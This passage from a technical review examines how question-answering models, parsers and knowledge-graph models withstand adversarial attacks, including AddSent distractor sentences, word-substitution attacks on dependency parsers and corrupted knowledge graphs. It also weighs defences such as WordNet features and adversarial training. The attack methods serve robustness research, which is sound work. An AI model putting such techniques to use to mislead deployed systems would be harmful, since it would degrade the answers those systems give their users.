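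The effect of the exact-match flag is especially hard to interpret. The flag may encourage the word matching that AddSent exploits, yet the most robust model in the table uses it. The flag may not make this model more vulnerable, or self-alignment may outweigh the vulnerability it adds.

Design differences other than syntax confound comparisons across the whole table. Among the designs without syntactic features, the share of F1 retained ranges from 38.2% for the single Match-LSTM to 59.4% for the single Mnemonic Reader. Other design choices can therefore produce a 21-point gap, easily enough to hide a modest effect of syntax. Eight designs are too few to separate the effects of so many differences by statistical adjustment.

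### Adding syntax to a pretrained transformer

All of these models predate BERT. SG-Net, by a different team from jNet's, adds an attention layer to BERT that follows the dependency tree. If $S_i$ contains word *i* and its ancestors in the tree, the attention that word *i* gives to word *j* is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \in S_i}\exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt{d})} \quad \text{if } j \in S_i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

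where *q* and *k* are vectors that the model computes from BERT's output, and *d* is their length. SG-Net then averages the layer's output equally with BERT's own.

Zhang and colleagues compared SG-Net with several other versions of BERT on SQuAD 2.0:

| Version | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1 | 86.8 |
| BERT with an extra ordinary attention layer | 84.2 | 86.9 |
| BERT with the syntactic layer, not averaged | 84.4 | 87.2 |
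| SG-Net | 85.1 | 87.9 |

An extra layer alone made almost no difference, so greater size does not explain SG-Net's gain. But the averaging might explain part of it, because Zhang and colleagues did not try averaging BERT's output with the output of an extra ordinary layer. On RACE's multiple-choice questions, SG-Net raised accuracy from 72.6% to 74.2%.

SG-Net also avoided the sharp drop in exact-match score that BERT showed on questions of more than 20 words. This advantage might help against AddSent, which is more effective on long questions, but better parsing would not stop a distractor from repeating the question's words.

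SG-Net's use of ancestors could even favour a distractor. In "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", the ancestors of "Chicago" are "city" and "moved", which both match words in the question. "Tadakatsu" and "1881" show that the sentence is about something else, but they depend on "moved" and are not ancestors of "Chicago". The syntactic layer therefore connects the fake answer directly to the matching words but not to the conflicting ones. This does not prove that SG-Net is more vulnerable, because BERT's output may already carry information about the conflict.

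Zhang and colleagues did not test SG-Net under AddSent or any other attack. The SQuAD 2.0 scores combine answerable and unanswerable questions, so they cannot show how SG-Net would respond when a passage contains both the correct answer and a distractor. Running AddSent on the four versions in the table would be a much better test than comparing SEDT with BiDAF, because all four start from the same pretrained model and one has an extra layer without syntax.

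## Controlled experiments with retraining and added lexical knowledge

Published models such as SEDT and BiDAF differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of one feature. A controlled experiment changes only the feature, or only the training data, and repeats the attack. Training data matters because a model may need to be trained on misleading sentences before it can learn to use a feature that identifies them.

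### Retraining on AddSent

Jia and Liang trained one BiDAF model on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus an AddSent version of each training example. They used the uncorrected AddSent sentences because paying crowdworkers to correct so many would have cost too much. The table shows F1 scores.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
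| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

AddSentMod produces the same kind of sentence as AddSent, with two superficial changes. It puts the sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person.

Retraining recovered 87% of the F1 that BiDAF lost under AddSent, but only 12% of what it lost under AddSentMod. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. A model that has learned this can resist AddSent without linguistic features, so adding them after such training would be a poor test of their value.

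### Removing the shortcuts with AddSentDiverse

Wang and Bansal changed the training sentences so that neither shortcut would work. Their program, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random point in the paragraph. It picks each fake answer at random from all SQuAD training answers of the same type, so a model can't identify the distractor by a particular name.

The method was tested on a BiDAF model with self-attention and ELMo, pretrained word vectors that vary with context. Adversarial examples made up 20% of the training data. The table shows F1 for three versions of this model.

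| Test | Ordinary training | Trained with AddSent | Trained with AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent (distractor at the end) | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Distractor at a random point | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| Distractor at the start | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| AddSentMod (start, new fake answers) | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

The middle column separates the effects of the two shortcuts. The AddSent-trained model lost 27.6 points when the distractor moved from the end to the start and another 5.1 when the fake answers changed, so position was the more important shortcut.

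Other training runs confirmed that the model handles distractors better when they appear near where they did in training. When the training distractors always came first, F1 was 79.81 on distractors at the start and 60.22 on distractors at the end. When they always came sixth, F1 was 64.42 at the start and 77.73 at the end. Wang and Bansal had predicted the second pattern because the sixth sentence of a SQuAD paragraph is usually at or near the end.

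AddSentDiverse and every test in the table use distractors built with AddSent's rules, so the model could have learned to reject any sentence that resembles a rearranged question. On AdvRACE, training with added sentences made RoBERTa reject an added sentence even when it gave the correct answer. Wang and Bansal did not test their model on added sentences that gave the correct answer, so their results show robustness only to distractors of one kind, in any position.

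### WordNet flags with two kinds of training

Wang and Bansal then added two flags to each word's vector. For a word in the question, one flag is on if the passage contains a WordNet synonym, and the other is on if the passage contains an antonym. Passage words get the same flags, based on the words in the question. If the question is about "domestic" television and the distractor is about "foreign" television, the antonym flag is on for both words.

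They trained the model with and without the flags on ordinary SQuAD and on SQuAD with AddSentDiverse. This is the most direct comparison available of how one question-answering model performs under AddSent with and without a lexical feature.

| Training | Flags | Original questions | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| Ordinary | yes | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| AddSentDiverse | no | 83.49 | 76.95 |
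| AddSentDiverse | yes | 84.49 | 78.91 |

The flags did not make the model more vulnerable to AddSent in either case. They raised F1 by about two points, while adversarial training raised it by more than 34.

Under AddSent, the flags added 2.15 points with ordinary training and 1.96 with adversarial training, although Wang and Bansal argue that the flags improve robustness only after adversarial training and describe the two ordinarily trained models' scores as very similar. Their argument fits the results on the original questions better. There, the flags made no difference after ordinary training but recovered almost all of the F1 lost through adversarial training.

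Both gains under AddSent are small and could be partly due to chance. If the test used Jia and Liang's 1,000 questions and the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, the 95% margin of error on the gain is about 3.1 points for the ordinary models and 2.6 for the adversarially trained ones. Both gains would exceed their margins only if the correlation were above roughly 0.75. Retraining adds further variation. One of the distractor-position runs appears to repeat the AddSentDiverse recipe, but it scored 76.33 on AddSent instead of 76.95.

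The test also favours the flags because AddSent takes its antonyms from WordNet, the same database used to set the flags. If an attacker used an antonym that WordNet does not list, the antonym flag would stay off. The flags also do not help with changed names, which were more common than antonyms in the successful distractors that Jia and Liang examined.

Wang and Bansal examined 138 wrong answers from their final model. In 46 of them, the model took its answer from the distractor, mostly because a name had been changed or because the distractor was faulty and did answer the question. Another 88 were on questions that the model also got wrong without a distractor.

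### Why a feature needs examples that show its use

A simplified model makes Wang and Bansal's argument precise. Suppose the model chooses between sentences, and the score of sentence *k* is

$$s_k = w\,o_k + u\,c_k$$

where $o_k$ is its word overlap with the question, and $c_k$ is 1 if it contains an antonym of a question word and 0 otherwise. The model learns the weights *w* and *u*, and it turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$ in the usual way, by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Training reduces the error $L = -\log p_{\text{true}}$, where "true" stands for the sentence with the correct answer. The effect of *u* on the error is

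$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \sum_k p_k c_k - c_{\text{true}}$$

If no sentence contains an antonym, this value is zero and the model learns nothing about the flag. If only a wrong sentence contains one, the value equals the probability the model gives to that sentence. Training then lowers *u* in proportion, and the flag becomes a penalty.

A lookalike sentence that the model gives a probability of 0.6 therefore changes *u* as much as sixty ordinary sentences given 0.01 each. In ordinary SQuAD, the model rarely gives a high probability to a wrong sentence that happens to contain an antonym of a question word. Sometimes the correct sentence contains one, which pushes *u* in the opposite direction.

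This explains why adversarial examples should help a model learn to use the flags, but not why the measured gain under AddSent was about the same without the flags. The margins of error are wide enough that there could be a real difference.

### The Knowledge Aided Reader

The Knowledge Aided Reader, by Wang and Jiang, uses a much larger part of WordNet. It can connect two words that are neither synonyms nor antonyms by following a chain of relations. For example, three links connect "keratin" to "parrot": keratin is a substance in feathers, feathers are part of a bird, and a parrot is a kind of bird.

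Let $S_w$ be the set of WordNet senses of a word *w*, and let $S^*_w(\kappa)$ be those senses plus all the senses that a chain of at most *κ* links can reach. Word $w_1$ has a connection to word $w_2$ if

$$S^*_{w_1}(\kappa) \cap S_{w_2} \neq \emptyset$$

For each word in the question and passage, a program lists the positions of the passage words to which it has a connection. The network uses these lists in two places:

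1. Before comparing the question with the passage, it takes a weighted average of the vectors of each word's connected passage words and combines it with the word's own vector. It then computes similarities with BiDAF's formula. In the question about a "borough", this brings information about "Brooklyn" into the vector for "borough", which makes the two easier to match.
2. When it compares the passage with itself, each word attends only to its connected words instead of to the whole passage.

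More connections helped only up to a point. The table shows F1 on ordinary development questions.

| Maximum links | Connections per word | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synonyms only) | 0.39 | 82.8 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 83.1 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 3.68 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 5.58 | 83.8 |

Wang and Jiang therefore used three links. Their model reached an F1 of 60.1 under AddSent and 72.3 under AddOneSent, compared with 58.5 and 67.0 for the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, the best of the five earlier models in their comparison. The 1.6-point lead under AddSent could easily be chance, but the lead under AddOneSent is larger, at 5.3 points.

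To measure the effect of WordNet, they replaced the two knowledge-aided attention layers with BiDAF's attention and R-Net's self-attention. The second row below gives the full model's scores minus the drops they reported.

| Version | Original questions | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 84.9 | 60.1 | 72.3 |
| Replacement attention | 80.7 | 52.3 | 63.2 |
| Loss | 4.2 | 7.8 | 9.1 |

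Leaving out the knowledge-aided layers reduced performance about twice as much under attack as on the original questions, so the layers did more than raise accuracy in general. The full model kept 71% of its F1 under AddSent, compared with 65% for the version without them.

However, the replacement removes WordNet and changes the attention mechanism at the same time. Limiting each word's attention to about two others might have helped regardless of where the connections came from. A better control would keep the attention layers but give them the same number of random connections. The experiment with different chain lengths keeps the attention mechanism and varies the knowledge, but Wang and Jiang reported it only for ordinary questions.

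It is also unclear how these connections would expose a distractor. The network receives only the positions of connected words, not the type of relation between them. Two links can lead from Brooklyn up to "borough" and down to a different borough, so a chain can connect a name with the one an attacker substitutes for it, which should make a distractor look more relevant.

The restricted self-attention also makes the result harder to explain. Jia and Liang suggested that the Mnemonic Reader was robust because it compares every passage word with every other. The Knowledge Aided Reader restricts these comparisons, yet it scored higher. Neither team tested its explanation separately, so the ablation supports only the claim that this combination of WordNet and attention helped against AddSent.

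### Training against small changes to word vectors

Some methods try to improve robustness without linguistic knowledge. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, trained BERT on altered word vectors instead of altered text. At each training step, their method calculates *g*, the direction in which a change to the input vectors would increase the model's error fastest. It then adds

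$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

to the vectors, where *ε* sets the size of the change, and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. For SQuAD the change was 1% of the length of the input vectors. The best version also used unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 as unlabelled examples, on which the model had to keep its predictions stable.

| Model | Original questions | AddSent | Loss |
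|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.4 | 61.0 | 30.4 |
| BERT with vector training | 92.4 | 63.5 | 28.9 |
| Knowledge Aided Reader | 84.9 | 60.1 | 24.8 |

The training reduced BERT's remaining shortfall in F1 by 6.4% under AddSent and by 11.6% on the original questions. Yang and colleagues concluded that the AddSent score improved mainly because the model became more accurate in general. One likely reason is that the method corrects oversensitivity by training the model to keep its answer after a small change, while AddSent succeeds because models already respond too little to changes that matter.

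The Knowledge Aided Reader almost matched BERT under the AddSent attack, although it uses GloVe vectors and scored 6.5 points lower on the original questions. Yang and colleagues point to its use of WordNet as an explanation. The two models also differ in almost every other way, so this comparison adds little to the evidence from the Knowledge Aided Reader's own ablation.

### Linguistic constraints on the answer

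Zhou and colleagues use linguistic constraints to penalise answers from sentences that conflict with the question. They call this posterior regularisation because it adjusts the posterior, the probabilities the network assigns to possible answers given the question and passage.

Training alternates between two steps. The method first uses the constraints to correct the network's probabilities, then trains the network on the right answers and, with a small weight, on the corrected probabilities. The constraints also have trainable parts, which learn to give positive scores to correct or reworded sentences and negative scores to misleading ones.

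Some attacks change the meaning, as AddSent does, and others replace words with synonyms. In the strongest test, Zhou and colleagues trained models on only one kind of attack and tested them on the other. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Model | Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | No constraints | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemonic Reader | change meaning | keep meaning | 52.0 | 68.4 |
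| Mnemonic Reader | keep meaning | change meaning | 35.5 | 55.9 |
| BERT | change meaning | keep meaning | 26.4 | 66.1 |
| BERT | keep meaning | change meaning | 48.8 | 77.2 |

Without constraints, training against one weakness often worsened the other. BERT scored 73.1 on synonym attacks after ordinary training, but only 26.4 after training on attacks that change the meaning, apparently because it had learned to treat any difference in wording as a change in meaning. The constraints removed most of this trade-off between overstability and oversensitivity.

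In some cases the constraints only repaired damage from the training. The Mnemonic Reader scored 68.4 on synonym attacks with constraints, compared with 67.0 after ordinary training. It improved more on attacks that change the meaning, from 41.9 after ordinary training to 55.9 with constraints.

An ablation on the Mnemonic Reader makes it less likely that these gains came from extra trainable parts instead of linguistic knowledge. One of the constraints uses a small neural network, without a dictionary or database, to compare the verbs in the question with those in the sentence. This constraint adds trainable parts but relatively little outside knowledge.

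| Constraints | Attacks that change meaning | Attacks that keep meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 63.6 |
| Verbs only | 66.3 | 63.3 |
| Synonyms and antonyms only | 70.2 | 66.8 |
| Names and dates only | 70.5 | 66.3 |
| All three | 72.4 | 69.7 |

The verb constraint did not improve F1 on either kind of attack when used alone, while the two constraints that rely on databases or an entity recogniser improved F1 on both. The verb network is not a perfect control because it still needs a tagger to find the verbs and has a different structure from the other two.

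As with the WordNet flags, the attack and the defence share a source. Some of the meaning-changing attacks come from AddSent, which uses WordNet antonyms, and the constraints also use WordNet to identify antonyms. If the synonym attacks used WordNet or ConceptNet too, the constraints could identify those substitutions from the same database. The results show that the method can use relations its databases contain, but it might be much less effective against attacks that avoid them.

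### Entity-guided training in 2026

ELECTRA is a transformer pretrained to detect words that another network has replaced. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* reports that training a 110-million-parameter version on AddSent examples, with guidance from an entity recogniser, raised its exact-match score on AddSent from 68.90 to 89.89.

The recogniser works only during training. For each question whose answer is a name, date or similar entity, it finds up to five other entities of the same type in the passage. If $S_{\text{correct}}$ is the model's score for the correct span and $S_i$ its score for the *i*-th rival, training reduces

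$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = -\log \frac{e^{S_{\text{correct}}}}{e^{S_{\text{correct}}} + \sum_i e^{S_i}}$$

along with the usual error. If a passage mentions 1998, 2015 and 2016 and the answer is 2015, the model has to score 2015 above the other two dates. This targets AddSent's fake answers directly, because they have the same type as the correct answer.

Training on AddSent examples without guidance had already reached 88.43, and the guided version scored 1.46 points higher. That gain may not come from the new training objective, because the guided version also had about 20% more training examples and gave extra weight to those with many entities.

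A larger concern is that the model may have already seen the test material. AddSent generated both the training and test distractors, so they have the same position, stock of fake answers and sentence patterns. Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF also did well under these conditions, but it failed on AddSentMod, which moves the distractor and uses new fake answers. The ELECTRA experiments include no test with either change.

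The passages probably overlap as well. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'*, the public AddSent file has 3,560 items, all based on SQuAD's development set. ELECTRA's training data included 1,779 AddSent items, one short of half the file. All the AddSent scores after retraining match a whole number of correct answers out of 1,780, so the two halves of the file probably served as training and test data.

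The file contains several versions of most questions, about 3.6 on average if it covers Jia and Liang's 1,000 questions. All versions of a question have the same original paragraph and correct answer, so a model trained on one version could remember the answer when tested on another. If the file were split in half at random, item by item, a test item from a question with four versions would have an 87.5% chance (1 − (1/2)³) of having at least one other version in the training half. Splitting by question or by article would avoid this, but the study does not describe how it divided the data.

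The ordinary SQuAD examples may overlap with the test too. There are 10,570 of them, the same number that Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SQuAD* lists for the development set. If they are the same questions, the model was trained on the original version of every AddSent question, with its answer.

The starting score may also come from a different set of questions, since no whole number of correct answers out of 1,780 gives 68.90%, but 2,453 out of 3,560 does. The rise from 68.90 to 89.89 is therefore weak evidence that the model became robust, and even weaker evidence that entity information was the cause. Even if the test set was entirely new, the 1.46-point gain from guidance would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5.

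### Syntax and reworded questions

None of the experiments above compares the same model with and without parse trees under attack. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2018) made that comparison in *Exploiting Rich Syntactic Information for Semantic Parsing with Graph-to-Sequence Model*, but for a different task. Semantic parsing turns a request into a formal query, such as a search for a round-trip flight from Los Angeles to Tacoma for less than 300 dollars.

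Their model represents each request as a graph that links each word to its neighbours and can also include links from the dependency and constituency trees. To test robustness, they translated flight requests into another language, such as Chinese, and back into English. They judged that 94% of the resulting requests kept their meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct queries.

| Links in the graph | Original requests | Reworded requests | Loss |
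|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | 84.8 | 78.7 | 6.1 |
| Word order and constituency | 84.9 | 79.9 | 5.0 |
| Word order and dependency | 85.2 | 82.3 | 2.9 |
| All three | 86.0 | 83.5 | 2.5 |

Dependency links provided most of the benefit, probably because rewording often changes word order without changing which noun is the object of which verb. In a second test, Xu and colleagues swapped two letters in up to five words per request, but did not alter the words that the formal query depended on. All versions became less accurate, but the one with all three kinds of links remained the best, and its lead grew with the number of misspelled words.

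This is good evidence that syntax can reduce oversensitivity, at least in semantic parsing, but it is weak evidence about AddSent. Dependency links help with rewording because they stay the same when the surface wording changes, whereas AddSent keeps the question's structure and changes its meaning. The same stability could therefore both help a model recognise a reworded question and lead it to accept a distractor.

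### Attacks aimed at the features themselves

None of the attacks in these experiments targets the added features. Wang and Bansal used AddSent to choose the most harmful distractor for each model, but only from a few ready-made versions. A direct test would search for text that exploits an added feature and, with equal effort, for text that fools the same model without that feature. Against the WordNet flags, such an attack could use opposites that WordNet lacks or words that turn on the wrong flag.

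A brief literature search found no such test for question answering, though one may exist. The closest match is from syntactic parsing. In *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023) trained dependency parsers for 14 languages with and without part-of-speech tags, then tested both on the same misspelled text. They created the misspellings by dropping, adding, swapping or replacing one letter in a chosen share of the content words.

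The table shows the average percentage of words for which each parser found both the correct head and the correct relation. For the last column, each parser received misspelled words but tags from the correctly spelled text.

| Parser | Tags | Correct spelling | All content words misspelled | Misspelled, with tags from correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition-based | no | 75.66 | 67.04 | – |
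| Transition-based | yes | 74.93 | 61.74 | 71.73 |
| Graph-based | no | 79.35 | 70.59 | – |
| Graph-based | yes | 77.44 | 59.23 | 72.45 |
| Sequence-labelling | no | 68.29 | 52.92 | – |
| Sequence-labelling | yes | 68.98 | 52.30 | 64.41 |

The transition-based parser builds the tree from left to right, while the graph-based one scores possible links between all pairs of words. Tags made both clearly more vulnerable. The graph-based parser lost 18.2 points with tags and 8.8 without. The sequence-labelling parser, which predicts one label per word and assembles the tree from the labels, lost only slightly more with these tags. With more detailed tags specific to each language, it stayed about two points ahead of the version without tags even when every content word was misspelled.

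The tagger's errors explain much of the harm. Its accuracy fell from 89.76% to 77.30% as misspellings increased, so the parsers received more wrong tags. When Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares supplied tags from the correct text, all three parsers did better on misspelled words with tags than without.

The training method may have exaggerated the effect. The parsers were trained on human-checked tags, so they weren't taught to discount wrong ones. But the misspellings were random, and an attacker who chose them to mislead the tagger could probably do more damage.

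## Tests that corrupt the parser or the knowledge source

A feature-augmented model can also fail because the tool that supplies its features makes a mistake. An attacker who can edit only the passage has to find words that the parser or database handles badly, while one who can edit the database can change the features directly without editing the passage.

### How one wrong link affects several words

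In the sentence "The ministers discussed the drought in southern Spain", either the discussion or the drought took place in Spain, and a parser has to choose one. The sentence answers the question "Where did the ministers discuss the drought?" if "Spain" depends on "discussed", but not if it depends on "drought".

Because each word in SG-Net's syntactic layer attends only to itself and its ancestors, the choice of one head changes the input of three words:

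| Word | Ancestors if the discussion was in Spain | Ancestors if the drought was in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | discussed | drought, discussed |
| southern | Spain, discussed | Spain, drought, discussed |
| in | Spain, discussed | Spain, drought, discussed |

If the attention weights for "Spain" are equal, the weight on "discussed" falls from a half to a third. A longer phrase would spread the error to more words. In SEDT, which describes each word by its dependents, the same mistake changes the descriptions of two other words, because "discussed" loses a dependent and "drought" gains one.

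### Small word changes that mislead parsers

Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, deliberately caused such errors in a graph-based parser by replacing up to 15% of the words in a sentence. An attack counted as successful if the parser made a new error, not counting links attached directly to a replaced word.

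The black-box version hides each word in turn to find those that matter most to the parser. BERT then suggests up to 50 substitutes for each, a tagger removes any with a different part of speech, and the attack keeps the most harmful one. The white-box version uses the parser's internal weights to find words that reduce

$$F(x)=\sum_m \max\Big[s(h_m,m)-\max_{j\neq h_m}s(j,m),\ -\epsilon\Big]$$

where $s(h,m)$ is the parser's score for making *h* the head of word *m*, and $h_m$ is the correct head. Each term is the correct head's lead over the best wrong one. The limit −*ε* stops the attack from wasting effort on links that are already clearly wrong.

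In one example, changing "stock" to "exchange" in "The link between the futures and stock markets ripped apart" caused four wrong links in the parse. The table shows the percentage of words with the correct head, followed by the attack's success rate.

| Parser's input | No attack | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 95.52 | 88.69 (51%) | 80.35 (77%) |
| Words and part-of-speech tags | 95.58 | 89.86 (44%) | 83.75 (69%) |
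| Characters | 95.73 | 85.89 (60%) | 83.25 (64%) |

Tags made this parser less vulnerable, but Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares found that they made a parser of the same design more vulnerable to misspellings. This is probably because Zheng and colleagues allowed only substitutes with the same part of speech, which kept the tags mostly correct, while the misspellings also caused tagging errors. Whether tags help or hurt seems to depend on whether the attack can change them.

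The parser was most vulnerable to changes in prepositions, which the main attack left alone. When Zheng and colleagues replaced only prepositions, they caused new errors in 67% of sentences with the black-box attack and 87% with the white-box attack. They also tried changing up to three words in one phrase to cause an error in a separate phrase of the same sentence, which worked on 35% and 40% of the sentences they tried.

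Damage to one sentence's parse usually cannot spread to another sentence. SG-Net's parser, for example, processes a passage one sentence at a time, so an attacker who appends a distractor can influence the distractor's parse but not the parse of the sentence with the true answer. To damage that parse, the attacker would have to rewrite the answer sentence, or perhaps confuse the program that splits the passage into sentences.

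A rewritten answer sentence must also keep its meaning, but these attacks did not require that. Zheng and colleagues accepted replacements such as "cat" for "dog", which preserve the grammar but could change the correct answer. Human judges found the original grammatical structure intact in only 75% of black-box and 80% of white-box examples.

Wang, Che and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*, imposed stricter rules. They took candidates from BERT, word vectors and two lexical databases, including WordNet, then filtered them in stages:

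| Requirements for a substitute | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Same part of speech | 89% |
| Also a similar word vector | 75% |
| Also no detected grammar errors | 71% |
| Also fluent in context | 44% |

The final rate is slightly below the 51% in the earlier black-box test, and judges found the structure intact in 85% of examples. How well a parser attack works therefore depends heavily on which changes the rules allow.

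An attacker who does not know which parser a question-answering system uses should also expect a lower success rate. In another test, Wang and colleagues altered sentences to fool one graph-based parser, and these succeeded 55.3% of the time. They succeeded 45.0% of the time against a copy trained from a different random start, and about 27% of the time against the same design with other word vectors.

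Other attacks change more of the sentence. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to rewrite whole sentences. The new sentences had no reference parses, so the study kept only those on which two other parsers agreed and compared the attacked parser with them. The share of words with a wrong head rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, though it was 18.3% in a human check of 50 rewritten sentences. *SHARP* instead searches for sentences that are fluent, keep the original meaning and mislead a parser or tagger.

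All these figures measure parsing errors, not how often a system that receives the parse would give a wrong answer.

### Wrong labels in models that use them

The most relevant test on question answering leaves the text unchanged and corrupts the semantic role labels, which record who did what to whom. *Semantics-aware BERT for Language Understanding* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced SemBERT, which adds these labels to BERT. In "Charlie sold a book to Sherry last week", the labels mark Charlie as the seller, the book as the thing sold, Sherry as the recipient and "last week" as the time.

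One test replaced some of the labels with random wrong ones and measured F1 on SQuAD 2.0. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on SG-Net's parses, but measured accuracy on SNLI, an entailment dataset.

| Labels made wrong | SemBERT, F1 on SQuAD 2.0 | SG-Net, accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.93 | 91.81 |
| 20% | 87.31 | 91.68 |
| 40% | 87.24 | 91.56 |
| 60% | – | 91.42 |
| 80% | – | 91.41 |
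| 100% | – | 91.38 |

These losses are small, but so were the gains from the added linguistic features. BERT alone scored 91.5 on SNLI, so the errors removed SG-Net's entire advantage and did little further damage. In a separate test with less training data, semantic role labels raised F1 on SQuAD 2.0 by 1.2 points, from 82.4 to 83.6. SemBERT's loss of 0.69 points could therefore be more than half of the gain from those labels.

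Both models keep BERT's output alongside the added features, which probably limits the harm. A model that lets a feature restrict its answers would be more vulnerable. The first SQuAD model considered only phrases from the constituency tree, so a wrong tree could remove the correct answer from the candidates.

It is also unclear whether the models were retrained on the wrong labels. Retraining would have let them learn to ignore the labels, which they could not do if the labels became unreliable only after training.

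Parser quality matters in other tasks too. *BiSyn-GAT+* (2022) reports that its syntax-based sentiment model did better with the more accurate of two parsers. But natural and random errors can fall anywhere, so average results could understate the damage from a few errors on the links around the answer.

### Altering every fact in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as "child – at location – classroom". Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained models with an intact graph, froze them, and then altered every link. They used five methods:

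- **Swapping** exchanges the relations of two randomly chosen links.
- **Replacement** gives a link the relation that a separate model considers least plausible.
- **Rewiring** connects an entity to one that was not its neighbour.
- **Deletion** removes all but ten links from the whole graph.
- **Learned replacement** trains a program by trial and error to choose implausible relations that keep the model accurate.

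They tested two question-answering models, RN and MHGRN, on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Both combine BERT with facts from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. The table shows accuracy.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
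| Swapping | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Replacement | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Rewiring | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Deletion | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Learned replacement | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |

Raw accuracy makes the models look more robust than they are, because a model without a graph already answers more than half the questions. A better measure is the share of the graph's benefit that remains:

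$$R=\frac{g(G')-g(\varnothing)}{g(G)-g(\varnothing)}$$

where *g* is accuracy with the altered graph $G'$, the original graph *G* or no graph. On CommonsenseQA, learned replacement preserved 52% of the benefit for RN and 56% for MHGRN. The other methods preserved almost none.

The recommendation models, KGCN and RippleNet, predict which music or films a user will choose. Their score, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks an item the user chose above one the user did not, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

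| Graph | Last.FM, KGCN | Last.FM, RippleNet | MovieLens, KGCN | MovieLens, RippleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.75 | 50.75 | 91.30 | 91.30 |
| Original | 55.99 | 56.23 | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Replacement | 55.98 | 56.22 | 96.50 | 97.45 |
| Rewiring | 55.98 | 53.74 | 96.24 | 93.42 |
| Deletion | 50.96 | 45.98 | 90.36 | 90.22 |
| Learned replacement | 56.04 | 56.28 | 96.53 | 97.25 |

### Robust to bad facts, or not using them

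A model that stays accurate with a corrupted graph may be good at ignoring bad facts, or it may never have used the facts' content. Raman and colleagues mention both possibilities but mainly doubt that the models use the graph as a person would. Comparing the alterations helps distinguish between the two explanations.

Deleting the links removed the whole benefit for the recommendation models, but the names of the relations hardly mattered. KGCN did not even need the right links. It still scored 55.91 on Last.FM with randomly chosen neighbours, while RippleNet fell to 51.04. This fits the second explanation better, because a model that doesn't use the relations doesn't have to overcome errors in them.

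On OpenBookQA, deleting almost every link changed accuracy by less than half a point, so the links seem to have contributed little when the models answered questions. RN still scored 64.80 when the graph's entire output was replaced with zeros, compared with 62.00 for the model without a graph. Part of the advantage may therefore come from training or from the extra network parts. But the test set has only 500 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about two points.

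Neither explanation fits CommonsenseQA as neatly. Swapping relations removed the graph's benefit, so the models did depend on its content. Learned replacement preserved about half of the benefit, but it was trained to find alterations that kept the answers correct, whereas an attack would look for alterations that made them wrong. The result shows that some nonsensical graphs still work, but it doesn't show that the models would withstand a graph designed to mislead them.

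People did not find the original facts very useful either. Raman and colleagues asked three people to rate the chains of facts that MHGRN had weighted most heavily on questions it answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original chains scored 0.08 for usefulness on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA, though the raters agreed with each other only slightly. The models may have used the graph for statistical associations that do not resemble an explanation.

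### Noise in a sentiment model's knowledge

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Network Towards Multiview Representation Learning for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, tested a model that does seem to use its knowledge source. The model classifies the opinion expressed about a particular thing, such as the food in a restaurant review. In "Try the local food, especially the decent Tinca", WordNet helps it connect "Tinca", a kind of fish, with "food".

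The model stores WordNet's information as a vector for each entry. Zhong and colleagues replaced some of these vectors with random numbers and tested the model on laptop reviews. It largely maintained its performance with 1%, 2% or 5% of the entries corrupted, but got worse at 20%. They concluded that the benefit of the knowledge did not come only from adding randomness to training.

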